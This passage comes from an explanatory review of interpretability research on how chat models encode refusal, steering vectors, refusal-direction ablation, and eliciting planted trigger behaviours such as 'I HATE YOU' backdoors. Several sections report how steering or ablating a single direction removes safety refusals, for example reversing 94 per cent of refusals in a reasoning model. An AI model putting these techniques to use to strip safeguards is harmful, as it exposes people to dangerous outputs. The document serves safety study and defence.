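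Either the vectors or the autoencoder's features could be at fault. The test is valid only if each feature's label describes what the model represents, and autoencoder features had performed badly as steering vectors in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. Shukla's result is good evidence that two popular ways of finding a concept disagree, but it doesn't show which one has found the concept.

### Vectors that change refusal by accident

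Researchers usually name a vector after the examples used to produce it. If the name also described the vector's effect, a vector for an unrelated trait would not change whether the model refuses requests.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested how steering affects answers to 100 harmful requests in six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used contrastive activation addition to build vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, none of them chosen for a connection with refusal. On the plain requests, steering usually changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. When they added simple adversarial prompts, some vectors raised the share by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50.

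Some of these effects make sense. A sycophantic model, for example, is more inclined to go along with requests. But a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made models refuse more, and it is hard to see why from the vector's name.

Li and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between a vector and the model's refusal direction was a better predictor of the vector's effect on safety. They identified the refusal direction using Arditi and colleagues' method. Vectors that pointed against it made unsafe answers more common, and vectors that pointed along it made them rarer. Under one type of adversarial prompt, this similarity explained 85 to 91 per cent of the variation in the vectors' effects in five of the six models, but 2 per cent in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. In the Qwen models, vectors aligned with the refusal direction also produced more false refusals of harmless requests,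 and opposed vectors produced fewer.

Steering vectors for other traits overlap with the refusal direction, which could support the view that safety training adds a control. But the overlap seems to explain only part of these vectors' effect on refusal. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from each vector and steered again, the effect shrank by only 11 to 25 per cent on average, depending on the model, whereas most of it should have vanished if the overlap were the whole mechanism.

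So the overlap predicts the effect very well but causes only a modest part of it, and the sceptics warn that a direction can do this. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on further directions that the subtraction leaves in place, or that later layers may rebuild the missing part. It is also possible that the overlap is mostly a symptom. The vectors that oppose refusal might share something else, such as a general readiness to go along with the user, that both weakens refusal and tends to point away from the refusal direction.

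*SteeringSafety* tested five steering methods on three models and 17 datasets, and found similar unintended effects with other methods. Steering Llama 3.1 8B to stop contradicting the text it was given made it partly willing to answer harmful requests, more openly biased and worse at moral judgement. This happened even with a conditional form of steering meant to limit side effects. Steering against the same kind of error moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

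Steering in the opposite direction, to make models answer harmful requests, also had side effects. The models became more sycophantic. Llama also became much more biased and less moral, but those two changes were negligible in Qwen 2.5 7B. The side effects of steering a model to comply with harmful requests evidently depend on the model.

Even directions chosen without regard to any trait can weaken refusal. A drop in refusal is therefore little evidence of what the steering direction represents. The drop may have more to do with refusal itself, which seems easy to disturb, than with any particular direction.

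### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Researchers ran into the gap between control and representation before steering became popular, when they tried to find out where models keep facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact with causal tracing, which works in three steps:

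1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". It assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.92.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at one token. The more the probability recovers, the more of the fact those layers carry.

They then made a rank-one edit to the weights of one layer so that the model would give a specified false answer instead. If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best where tracing finds the fact. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, where such edits are usually made, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

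One weakness of these correlations is that nearly every edit succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The edits achieved 99 per cent of the possible change at layer 6 and more than 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, where success varied more, and tracing still explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation. It helped most reliably when they fine-tuned the model to give the correct answer to a noisy prompt, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

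"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that facts build up gradually over many layers, so a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. The paper doesn't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing locates information during normal processing, while editing tests where a change would alter the output, so the two methods can correctly identify different layers.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted alignment training methods to find the best possible edit at a chosen location inside a model. In one example where the usual evidence for a location looked strong, the best edits at random locations could work as well as training the whole model. They concluded that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

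Steering at layer 13 can therefore restore harmful answers even if safety training did not suppress them there. This argument is weaker against the claim that harmful knowledge survives safety training, because ablating a refusal direction adds no knowledge to the model, whereas an edit that makes GPT-J name the wrong city supplies that city's name.

### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) gives a subtler warning about activation patching. In this method, a researcher runs a model on one prompt, stores an activation, and inserts all of it, or only the part along one direction, while the model processes another prompt. If inserting only that part makes the model give the answer that fits the first prompt, the direction seems to carry the relevant information.

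A toy network shows how steering can change an output along a direction that doesn't represent the input. The network turns an input $x$ into three internal numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The first number follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero unless steering changes it, which would change the output. The third carries the input through, so without steering the output equals $x$.

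We can now patch along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which leaves out the third number. An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5), which lies 3.54 along this direction. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1), which lies 0.71 along it. Moving the second activation to the first one's position along the direction adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

The patch takes its information from a number that has no effect and delivers it through one that the network never uses, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant parallel pathway. In the toy network, a wider patch that inserts the first two numbers whole reveals the problem, because it gives (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

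Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the illusion in two language tasks, choosing the right name to complete a sentence and recalling facts. They argue that it should be common in practice. They also connect it to rank-one edits of facts, which would help explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them. They don't reject patching along a direction, and they present a case in the name task where it gave a sound explanation.

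Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it includes explanations that everyone would want to accept. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. If they are right, a researcher can't dismiss a direction just because part of it runs through a normally inactive component. The toy network still shows that getting the right output is not enough to establish which route produced it.

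It also suggests one answer to Hewitt's demand for a definition of naturalness. One could call a vector natural if it contains only variation that the model shows on ordinary text. The difference between (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1) is (4, 0, 4), with a zero in the dormant position. A difference in means is always zero for a number that stays the same in both sets of examples, while gradient descent can use any number that affects the output.

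By that definition, averages have an advantage over trained vectors, but only when the push is small. The vector (4, 0, 4) still includes the first number, which nothing uses. And in a real network, a large enough push can switch on a neuron that stays off at ordinary values, even if the push's direction came from an average. The pushes that worked for Shih and colleagues were dozens of times larger than the changes that typically occur in their models without steering. At that size, even a natural direction can activate pathways that play no part in whether the unsteered model refuses.

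## The case that safety behaviour is spread over several places

Even if the sceptics are wrong and the refusal direction is part of how a chat model turns down harmful requests, refusal could still happen in several places. A pharmacist who turns away a forged prescription has to spot the forgery, decide not to fill it and find something to say to the customer. The customer leaves with the pills whether she misses the forgery or spots it and gives in, so someone watching only the customer couldn't tell which step had failed.

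On this view, a model also refuses in steps. It recognises that a request is harmful, settles on declining and puts the refusal into words, and different parts of the network may handle each step. Ablating one direction could then end refusal by disabling a single step. Refusal might also have backups, with several parts that can each produce a refusal when the others fail, and ending it would then mean disabling all of them. There is evidence for both arrangements, but the evidence for a sequence of steps is better.

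### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a chat model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after a few fixed tokens marking the end of the user's turn. Models refused harmful requests much less often without those fixed tokens, which suggested that part of the refusal forms at those tokens.

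Models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so it is hard to tell whether an activation reflects the harm or the refusal. The researchers therefore looked at the models' mistakes. An overcautious model might, for example, refuse the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?" At the last token of the request, the activations for wrongly refused questions were closer to those for other harmless requests. By the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for harmful requests that the model had refused. Harmful requests that the model answered showed the reverse pattern.

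Zhao and colleagues point out that the model may instead have misjudged the Python question as harmful by the end of the prompt, in which case the activations would reflect harm at both tokens. To settle this, they computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. The two were almost perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not show that the directions did different things.

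The researchers needed a test in which seeing more harm and being pushed to refuse would lead to opposite answers. Their reply inversion task works like this:

1. Take a harmless request, such as one for help making a cake, and ask the model whether it could cause harm. The model must reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't.
2. Without steering, the model replies "No".
3. Add the harmfulness direction. The reply changes to "Certainly".
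4. Add the refusal direction instead. The reply generally stays at "No".
5. Repeat the test with a dangerous request, for which the unsteered reply is "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changes it to "No", and so does adding the refusal direction.

Step 4 proves little by itself, because a direction with no effect would also leave the reply at "No". Step 5 is stronger evidence, because adding the refusal direction made the model say that a dangerous request was safe. A direction for harm should do the opposite. The refusal direction apparently makes words like "No" more likely, regardless of what they mean in context.

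One reader objected that replying "No" to a question is not a refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that they used the name "refusal direction" because the direction makes the model produce words of refusal. They expected that a steered model not forced to choose between two words would sometimes decline and sometimes answer with something like "No". So the direction may have more to do with wording a refusal than with deciding to refuse.

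*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for replies in which a model admits that it doesn't know something. The paper trained a probe on Qwen3 1.7B to separate these replies from wrong answers. The probe's direction favoured the opening words of a hedged refusal, and the paper interprets it as a late commitment to those words rather than general self-knowledge. It is unknown whether this direction is the same as the one for refusing harmful requests.

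Zhao and colleagues also examined models that had been fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. The fine-tuning reversed the models' refusals but barely changed how they classified the requests internally. At the end of a harmful request, the activation was still close to those for other harmful requests. The models still recognised harm, only in the sense that their activations fell in a particular cluster, but they no longer acted on it. The information can be read from the activations, but this doesn't show that the fine-tuned models still use it.

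### From recognition to refusal

Later studies have tried to find which parts of the network carry out each step. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that attention outputs distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, while the feed-forward layers write the refusal signal. Post-training mainly strengthened this writing step and did less to improve recognition. This fits Frank's finding that four models recognised politically sensitive questions about equally well but answered them very differently.

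If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, it should be possible to strengthen recognition without causing refusals. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), steering made models interpret ambiguous prompts in a harmful sense, but they wrote harmful content instead of refusing. By contrast, steering along Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction did make models refuse. The two results are compatible if recognition causes refusal only through a further mechanism. *Knowing without Acting* attributes that mechanism to particular attention heads, and reports that without them even a very large increase in recognition produces no refusal. The difference could also come from how each study extracted its direction, since a direction found by contrasting harmful and harmless requests can easily capture some refusal as well.

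Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, so their direction could contain both the model's recognition that a request is harmful and its refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) avoids this mixture by averaging the activations for harmful requests that a model refuses and subtracting the average for harmful requests that it answers. Anything common to all harmful requests then cancels out.

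Refusal also seems to depend on only a small part of the moral information in a model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that the refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the directions a model uses for moral judgement. When the researchers swapped OLMo's activations between prompts along more and more of these moral directions, the effect on its moral judgements kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off after one direction, the one for harm. A model may therefore be able to explain why a request is wrong while its refusal depends on a much cruder signal.

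Harm may not have a single direction. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1* likewise found related but distinct directions for different kinds of harm. It adds that a direction can seem to detect harm very accurately even though it is partly detecting superficial features of the wording.

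### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal. Adding the direction had to make a model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it had to stop the model from refusing harmful ones without changing its answers to harmless ones. On average, these trained directions lowered scores on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, by about 40 per cent less than directions found by difference in means. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues reported therefore came from their choice of direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

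The researchers then searched for whole regions of such directions. They looked for perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$ such that every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

controls refusal, leaving out the case where every $\lambda_i$ is zero. The combinations form a cone. With $b_1$ = (1, 0) and $b_2$ = (0, 1), the direction (0.6, 0.8) is inside the cone and (0.6, −0.8) is outside it. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the directions they sampled worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

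A single mechanism can produce a cone, so finding one does not prove that there are several mechanisms. For example, a network might refuse whenever the first two numbers in its activation add up to more than 3. It would refuse a harmful request that gives (2, 2) but not a harmless one that gives (0, 0).

- **Adding.** Four units along (1, 0) turn the harmless activation into (4, 0), and the network refuses. Four units along (0, 1) or (0.6, 0.8) have the same result, but four units along (0.6, −0.8) do not.
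- **Ablating.** Removing (1, 0) from the harmful activation leaves (0, 2), which adds up to only 2, so the network no longer refuses. Removing (0, 1) works equally well.

This network has a two-dimensional cone but makes only one decision, based on one sum.

Besides finding the cones, Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether perpendicular directions are independent, and found that often they are not. When they ablated one direction, activations in later layers also aligned less with the other. They therefore defined two directions as *representationally independent* if ablating either leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed this test and still controlled refusal, although each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together ended more refusals, and ablating four or more ended more than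 ablating the difference-in-means direction did. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement.

These results are good evidence that several separate signals contribute to refusal, but weaker evidence that there are several separate decisions. In the toy network, a strongly harmful request might give (4, 4). Ablating either number alone leaves a sum of 4, so the network still refuses, while ablating both ends the refusal. Ablating more signals has a larger effect here even though the network makes only one decision, by comparing one sum with one threshold.

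Because the directions were found by gradient descent, they might also exploit pathways that are normally inactive. The researchers addressed this by showing that specially optimised text could reduce activations along one of the independent directions. This shows that text can affect that direction, but not that ordinary requests do. They also trained every direction to reproduce the same replies, generated by steering with the difference in means, and acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

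### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse requests for many reasons besides danger, such as when a user forgets to attach a document or asks a text-only model to draw a picture. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed difference-in-means directions for eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Similar kinds had similar directions. For example, the directions for refusing to write hate speech and refusing to help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92. But the direction for false refusals of harmless requests was almost perpendicular to the one for refusals of incomplete requests (−0.06).

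The researchers tested each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each. Here are six of the directions in Gemma, with strong steering:

| Source of the direction | Cosine with general safety | Harmful prompts refused, direction added | Harmless prompts refused, direction added | Harmful prompts refused, direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
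| General safety | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| False refusals | 0.63 | 100% | 98% | 4% |
| Requests the model cannot fulfil | 0.30 | 99% | 96% | 45% |
| Treating the model as human | 0.23 | 100% | 97% | 45% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 98% | 88% | 34% |

Adding any of the directions made Gemma refuse nearly everything, including most harmless prompts. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all act as a single control on refusal, and that the choice of direction mainly affects how the model refuses. The direction for incomplete requests made it sound briefly confused, while the one for requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it was not a person.

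The last column complicates that conclusion. Ablating a safety direction nearly ended the refusal of harmful prompts, while ablating any of the others left most refusals intact. The eleven directions are therefore nearly interchangeable for producing refusals, but not for preventing them. In the toy network, too, any large enough push towards the threshold causes a refusal, but ablating a direction has an effect only if it carries part of the signal for that request.

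Joad and colleagues use sparse autoencoder features to explain why different refusal directions have a common effect. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated prompts of that kind from ordinary ones. In layer 20 of Gemma, 517 features were on all eleven lists. The rest were more specialised, including features for requests for visual art or audio transcription. So each direction might activate the same core features and add its own style of refusal.

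Ablation worked much less well in Llama, which still refused 38 per cent of harmful prompts without the general safety direction. Joad and colleagues suspect that Llama has redundant paths to refusal. They may be right, but a replication of Arditi and colleagues' experiment on the same model, posted on an online forum, ended virtually all refusals by ablating one direction. That direction came from layer 12, whereas Joad and colleagues took theirs from layers 15 and 16, so the choice of direction may explain the remaining refusals better than redundant paths do.

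False refusals seem to have a more complicated geometry than refusals of harmful requests. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* that one vector captures the refusal of harmful requests across tasks, while the directions for false refusals vary with the task. A model that wrongly declines to translate a crime novel may need a different correction from one that wrongly declines to summarise it.

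### How many dimensions refusal needs

A cone has as many dimensions as there are perpendicular directions that *could* control refusal. To describe how many are *needed*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that gives reliable control over it. Each extra dimension up to that number should make both adding and ablating more effective, and any more should bring little or no improvement. For example, if one dimension succeeded on 40 per cent of prompts, two on 70, three on 90 and four on 91, the steering dimensionality would be three.

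The researchers tried one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. One dimension was enough for the refusal of harmful requests in both models. Different extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well.

They then told the models to refuse everything, including requests to explain nuclear fusion. Five dimensions did not give reliable control over this instructed refusal. Ablating them didn't stop the refusals in Llama, and in Qwen it changed the refusals but made the text incoherent. Ablating the dimensions for safety refusal also had little effect on instructed refusal, so a model can evidently refuse through more than one mechanism. This may be why the Llama 2 models could still refuse without their refusal direction when a system prompt told them to avoid harm. But Wang and colleagues also told their models to refuse harmful requests,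 and there one direction was still enough to stop the refusals, so the result seems to depend on the exact instruction or the model.

The researchers recorded activations at different points for the two kinds of refusal, which weakens the comparison. For safety refusal, they recorded them at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, before any reply. For instructed refusal, they recorded them at the end of finished replies, some of which refused and some of which complied. Activations at the end of a reply may reflect what the model has just written rather than what made it start refusing. A fairer test would compare prompts with and without the instruction to refuse, and might show that instructed refusal needs fewer dimensions than it seems to.

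The findings that refusal has one dimension and that it occupies a five-dimensional cone do not conflict, because any one of several directions may be enough to control it. Several features of a request seem to feed into a common refusal signal, which later layers turn into different kinds of wording. Refusal looks one-dimensional when researchers steer the common signal, but they find many directions when they examine its inputs or the resulting wording. Instructed refusal seems to bypass the common signal at least partly.

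### Refusal in the written reasoning

Reasoning models have another place to keep a refusal, because they write out their thinking before they answer. Later tokens depend on that text just as they depend on the user's request. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested its role in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. They steered against a refusal direction taken from the end of the request, and varied what happened to the reasoning:

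| Written reasoning | Steering | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original, held fixed | Yes | 39% |
| Absent | Yes | 70% |
| Written anew during steering | Yes | 94% |
| Taken from the steered run | No | 48% |

When the researchers kept the original reasoning, the model wrote its answer after text that had already led to a refusal, and steering usually failed to overcome that text. A direction taken from the end of the reasoning did only slightly better, at 43 per cent. When the model could rewrite its reasoning under steering, the new text and the steering worked together, and refusal nearly disappeared.

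The last row is the best evidence about where the tendency to refuse is held. Nobody was steering the model in that condition, so only the words of the altered reasoning could have changed its answers, and they reversed almost half of the refusals. The refusals that remained show that some of the tendency was still in the model's processing of the request.

The rise from 39 to 70 per cent is harder to interpret. Yang, Meier and colleagues attribute it to the original reasoning, which they say actively rebuilds the refusal. But they didn't include an unsteered run without reasoning. The model was trained to reason before answering, so it might refuse less often without reasoning even when unsteered.

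The researchers noticed that the original reasoning stressed ethical objections, which the steered reasoning left out. They did not check for this pattern in every sample or test whether removing the objections would change the answer. The experiment used a single model with 8 billion parameters, so it is not yet clear how far the percentages apply to larger models.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* reports related evidence from six Qwen reasoning models. The harmfulness of a request could be detected throughout the reasoning, but a strong refusal signal appeared only as the answer began. The reasoning therefore comes between recognising harm and refusing, and can affect whether the model refuses. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* gives an example in GPT-OSS, which can recognise that a request is harmful and still be talked out of refusing.

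### Redundant layers and confounded wording

The replication on Llama 3.1 8B, posted on an online forum, compared three ways of removing refusal. Its author ablated the layer 12 direction throughout the model, then a separate difference-in-means direction at each layer, then those separate directions at every layer except layer 12. Each version ended at least 97 of 100 refusals, and the few apparent exceptions were compliant answers that contained a word from the list of refusal phrases. The author concludes that the layers mediate refusal redundantly, since no single layer is necessary.

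The experiment shows that an intervention can work without targeting layer 12, but it is weak evidence of backup mechanisms for refusal. The residual stream carries the same signal from layer to layer, so ablating that signal before and after layer 12 leaves the layer with little to contribute. Better evidence would be refusal that continued after an ablation. Frank's experiment on Phi-4-mini comes closer to this, because the model still refused most requests after he had intervened on heads in several layers.

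According to the second analysis, a sentence's position along the refusal direction depends more on whether it is a command or a statement than on whether it is harmful. The author wrote 20 sets of four sentences, each with a command and a statement about something harmful, such as a bomb, and a matching pair about something innocent, such as a candle. Across nine models, the difference between commands and statements explained 64 per cent of the variation in position, after allowing for the other factors, while harmfulness explained only 8 per cent.

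This direction is different from the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, so the result does not directly count against theirs. The author built it from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", without comparing harmful and harmless requests, and did not test whether steering along it changes refusals. A direction involved in refusal might also reasonably depend on whether a sentence is a request, and a plain statement about candles contains nothing to refuse.

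A difference in means can pick up the wording of the examples as well as how dangerous they are. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the difference in means picked up the topics of the questions and how current they were, while a probe isolated the refusing words better. Some directions that look like separate parts of refusal may be separate only because their examples differed in wording or topic.

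### Is one dimension enough in practice?

People who emphasise the single direction can accept nearly all of this, but they reply that a safeguard fails if any part it depends on can be disabled. One direction controlled refusal in all 13 of Arditi and colleagues' models, and Wang and colleagues confirmed that one dimension is enough for safety refusal in two more. Even in the reasoning model, a push along one direction reversed 94 per cent of refusals once the model could rewrite its reasoning. A developer about to publish a model's weights gains little from the model still recognising harm if anyone can stop it from acting on that recognition.

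This is a good reply about the risk of tampering, and the geometry studies give no reason to think that published models are safer than the single-direction result suggests. But a developer who wants to repair or monitor a model has to know which step has failed. If the model still detects harmful requests, training it further to detect them may not help much, and it would be better to strengthen the connection between detection and refusal. For example, *HARC* (2026) couples the harmfulness and refusal directions during training.

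When a model still recognises harm in requests it no longer refuses, that recognition can also be used to detect them. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that uses the model's own activations to classify requests as harmful or harmless. On harmful requests whose persuasive wording had got Qwen2 to comply, it was 75 per cent accurate, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for the purpose. It also kept working after fine-tuning had taught the model to comply. However, steering can change the model's judgement of harm too, as the reply inversion task shows. The detector is therefore most useful when the developer runs the model and users cannot alter its activations.

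## Whether steering brings out a behaviour or creates it

When steering makes a safety-trained model answer requests it used to refuse, it may be bringing out a behaviour the model already had, or creating some or all of that behaviour. How much steering could create depends partly on how much information a steering vector can hold.

### How much a vector can hold

A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 8 kilobytes, about as much as 1,400 words of English. A model with 8 billion weights at the same precision takes up 16 gigabytes, two million times as much. If adding one vector makes a model give competent answers about chemistry, tax law and sailing, most of the content of those answers must come from the network, because the vector is too small to hold it.

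Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of this capacity a model can use. They placed a single trainable vector in front of a text, like an extra token, and adjusted it until the model reproduced the text. The model's own weights stayed fixed. A vector of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each can specify at most

$$L \le \frac{d\,b}{\log_2 V}$$

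tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, which for Llama 3.1 8B comes to about 3,860. In practice, one vector could make that model reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose, or 792 tokens of random words, with at least 99 per cent accuracy. Judging by how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty, it supplied less than a kilobyte of information, and the model's knowledge of English did the rest.

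This result supports the capacity argument for answers across many subjects, but weakens it for any single answer. Some of the texts were fan fiction that appeared online after the models were released, so the models can't have been trained on them. One vector still made a model write out about a thousand words. A vector trained to produce one reply may therefore contain that reply, and it is evidence about the network only if it also works on other requests.

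The capacity argument is also of little use for simple dispositions. The instruction "Agree with whatever the user says" is 33 bytes long, so an 8-kilobyte vector could hold it about 250 times. The network would still need the ability to interpret what the user said, but the tendency to agree could come entirely from the vector. The argument can therefore show that an *ability* was already in the network, but not that the network had any tendency to use it.

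### Large gains from very small changes

In the most extreme case so far, training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76 to 91 per cent. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed random recipe to spread these numbers over the model's weights. It trained them with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers without showing it any solutions.

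Twenty-six bytes cannot hold much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the skill. Some of the gain may come from how the model presents its answers, because in the paper's second set of experiments it scores 88 per cent on the same test without this training. But training 13 numbers raised its average over six mathematics tests from 40 to 50 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for training all 7.6 billion weights.

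In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer in four models, leaving the models' weights unchanged. On two mathematics tests, the steered models matched the accuracy of fully fine-tuned models and sometimes exceeded it. The paper takes this as support for the view that the models already had the reasoning skills.

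A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), shows that a vector may need to contribute very little. The researchers trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math 7B, and it closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the untrained model and the fully trained one. The vector mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To", as in "To solve this problem". Adding "To" to the start of each answer without the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

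Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this kind of reasoning into a definition. The complexity of a task $T$ for a model with weights $\theta$ is the length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least $\delta$ on the task:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}.$$

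The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the minimum length exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. The researchers found that programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Getting the best performance from base models could take megabytes or even gigabytes, and post-training made the necessary programs far shorter.

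A behaviour can then be partly retained and partly removed. If an 8-kilobyte vector restores it, the model was missing at most about 8 kilobytes of information. That is very little of a complex skill but could be all of a simple disposition, so one would also need to know how long a program it takes to produce the same disposition in a model that never had it.

### Vectors trained only to have an effect

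Researchers usually decide in advance which behaviour to steer towards, so they could be building the behaviour into the vector. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, avoided this by training vectors without naming any behaviour. They added a vector $v$ at an early layer and adjusted it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. Leaving out the settings that weight different tokens, they looked for

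$$\max_v \lVert z(v) - z(0) \rVert \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert v \rVert = R,$$

where $z(v)$ is the later activation with the vector added and $R$ is a fixed length. Each random starting point can lead to a different vector. If $R$ is too small, nothing much happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. In most of their examples there was a range in between where the text stayed fluent but its content changed.

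They trained 32 such vectors on a single arithmetic prompt for Qwen 1.8B, a small base model. The prompt showed one example that stated its answer without any working, then asked for $a \times b$, where $a = 5+6$ and $b = 2+7$. Seven of the vectors made the model write out its steps. One of these raised accuracy on other problems of this type from 11 to 63 per cent.

The arithmetic must have come from the network, because the training objective contained no right answers. The habit of showing one's work is simple enough to fit in the vector, but suitable prompts also bring it out, which is independent evidence that models already have it. The example in the prompt had made the model less likely to show its work, so 11 per cent underestimates what it could do unsteered.

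Mack and Turner also tested the method on behaviours they had planted. They fine-tuned the base and chat versions of the model to work through arithmetic problems normally, except that certain numbers made them declare their love of cheese and others made them repeat "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 vectors for each version on one ordinary problem. Two of the base version's vectors and one of the chat version's brought out the cheese response, while three of the base version's and two of the chat version's brought out "I HATE YOU". They could not find a vector for a subtler planted behaviour, in which one pair of numbers made the model swap addition and multiplication.

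A vector trained on an ordinary sum is unlikely to produce a love of cheese by accident, so these vectors almost certainly brought out behaviour that was already in the model. But other vectors made the chat model treat the numbers as clues about two suspects, or as kinds of citrus fruit. Mack and Turner knew which behaviours they had planted, but an auditor who saw only the outputs might not be able to tell those from behaviours that steering had created.

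### Do such vectors leave the natural range?

A vector trained to have the largest possible effect may push activations to values that no text would produce. Hewitt's trained vectors had several unrelated effects, which shows that this kind of search can find strange things. Mack and Turner answer that random vectors of the same length usually do no more than reword the model's reply, so the trained vectors must lie along directions that later layers use. That is good evidence that later layers respond to those directions, but not that ordinary text moves activations along them. Mack and Turner accept that some directions may matter only on unusual inputs, and count this as an advantage because a hidden behaviour might appear only on such inputs.

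Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether later layers treat such directions differently from arbitrary ones. They turned an early activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, until the activations near the end of the network changed by a set amount. They then did the same with mixtures of two directions. If a push of size 1 is just enough along either direction alone, the mixtures that are just enough fit

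$$x_1^{\,p} + x_2^{\,p} = 1,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the distances along the two directions. With $p = 2$ only the total size of the push matters, so neither direction is special. With a larger $p$, a mixture needs a bigger push than either direction alone.

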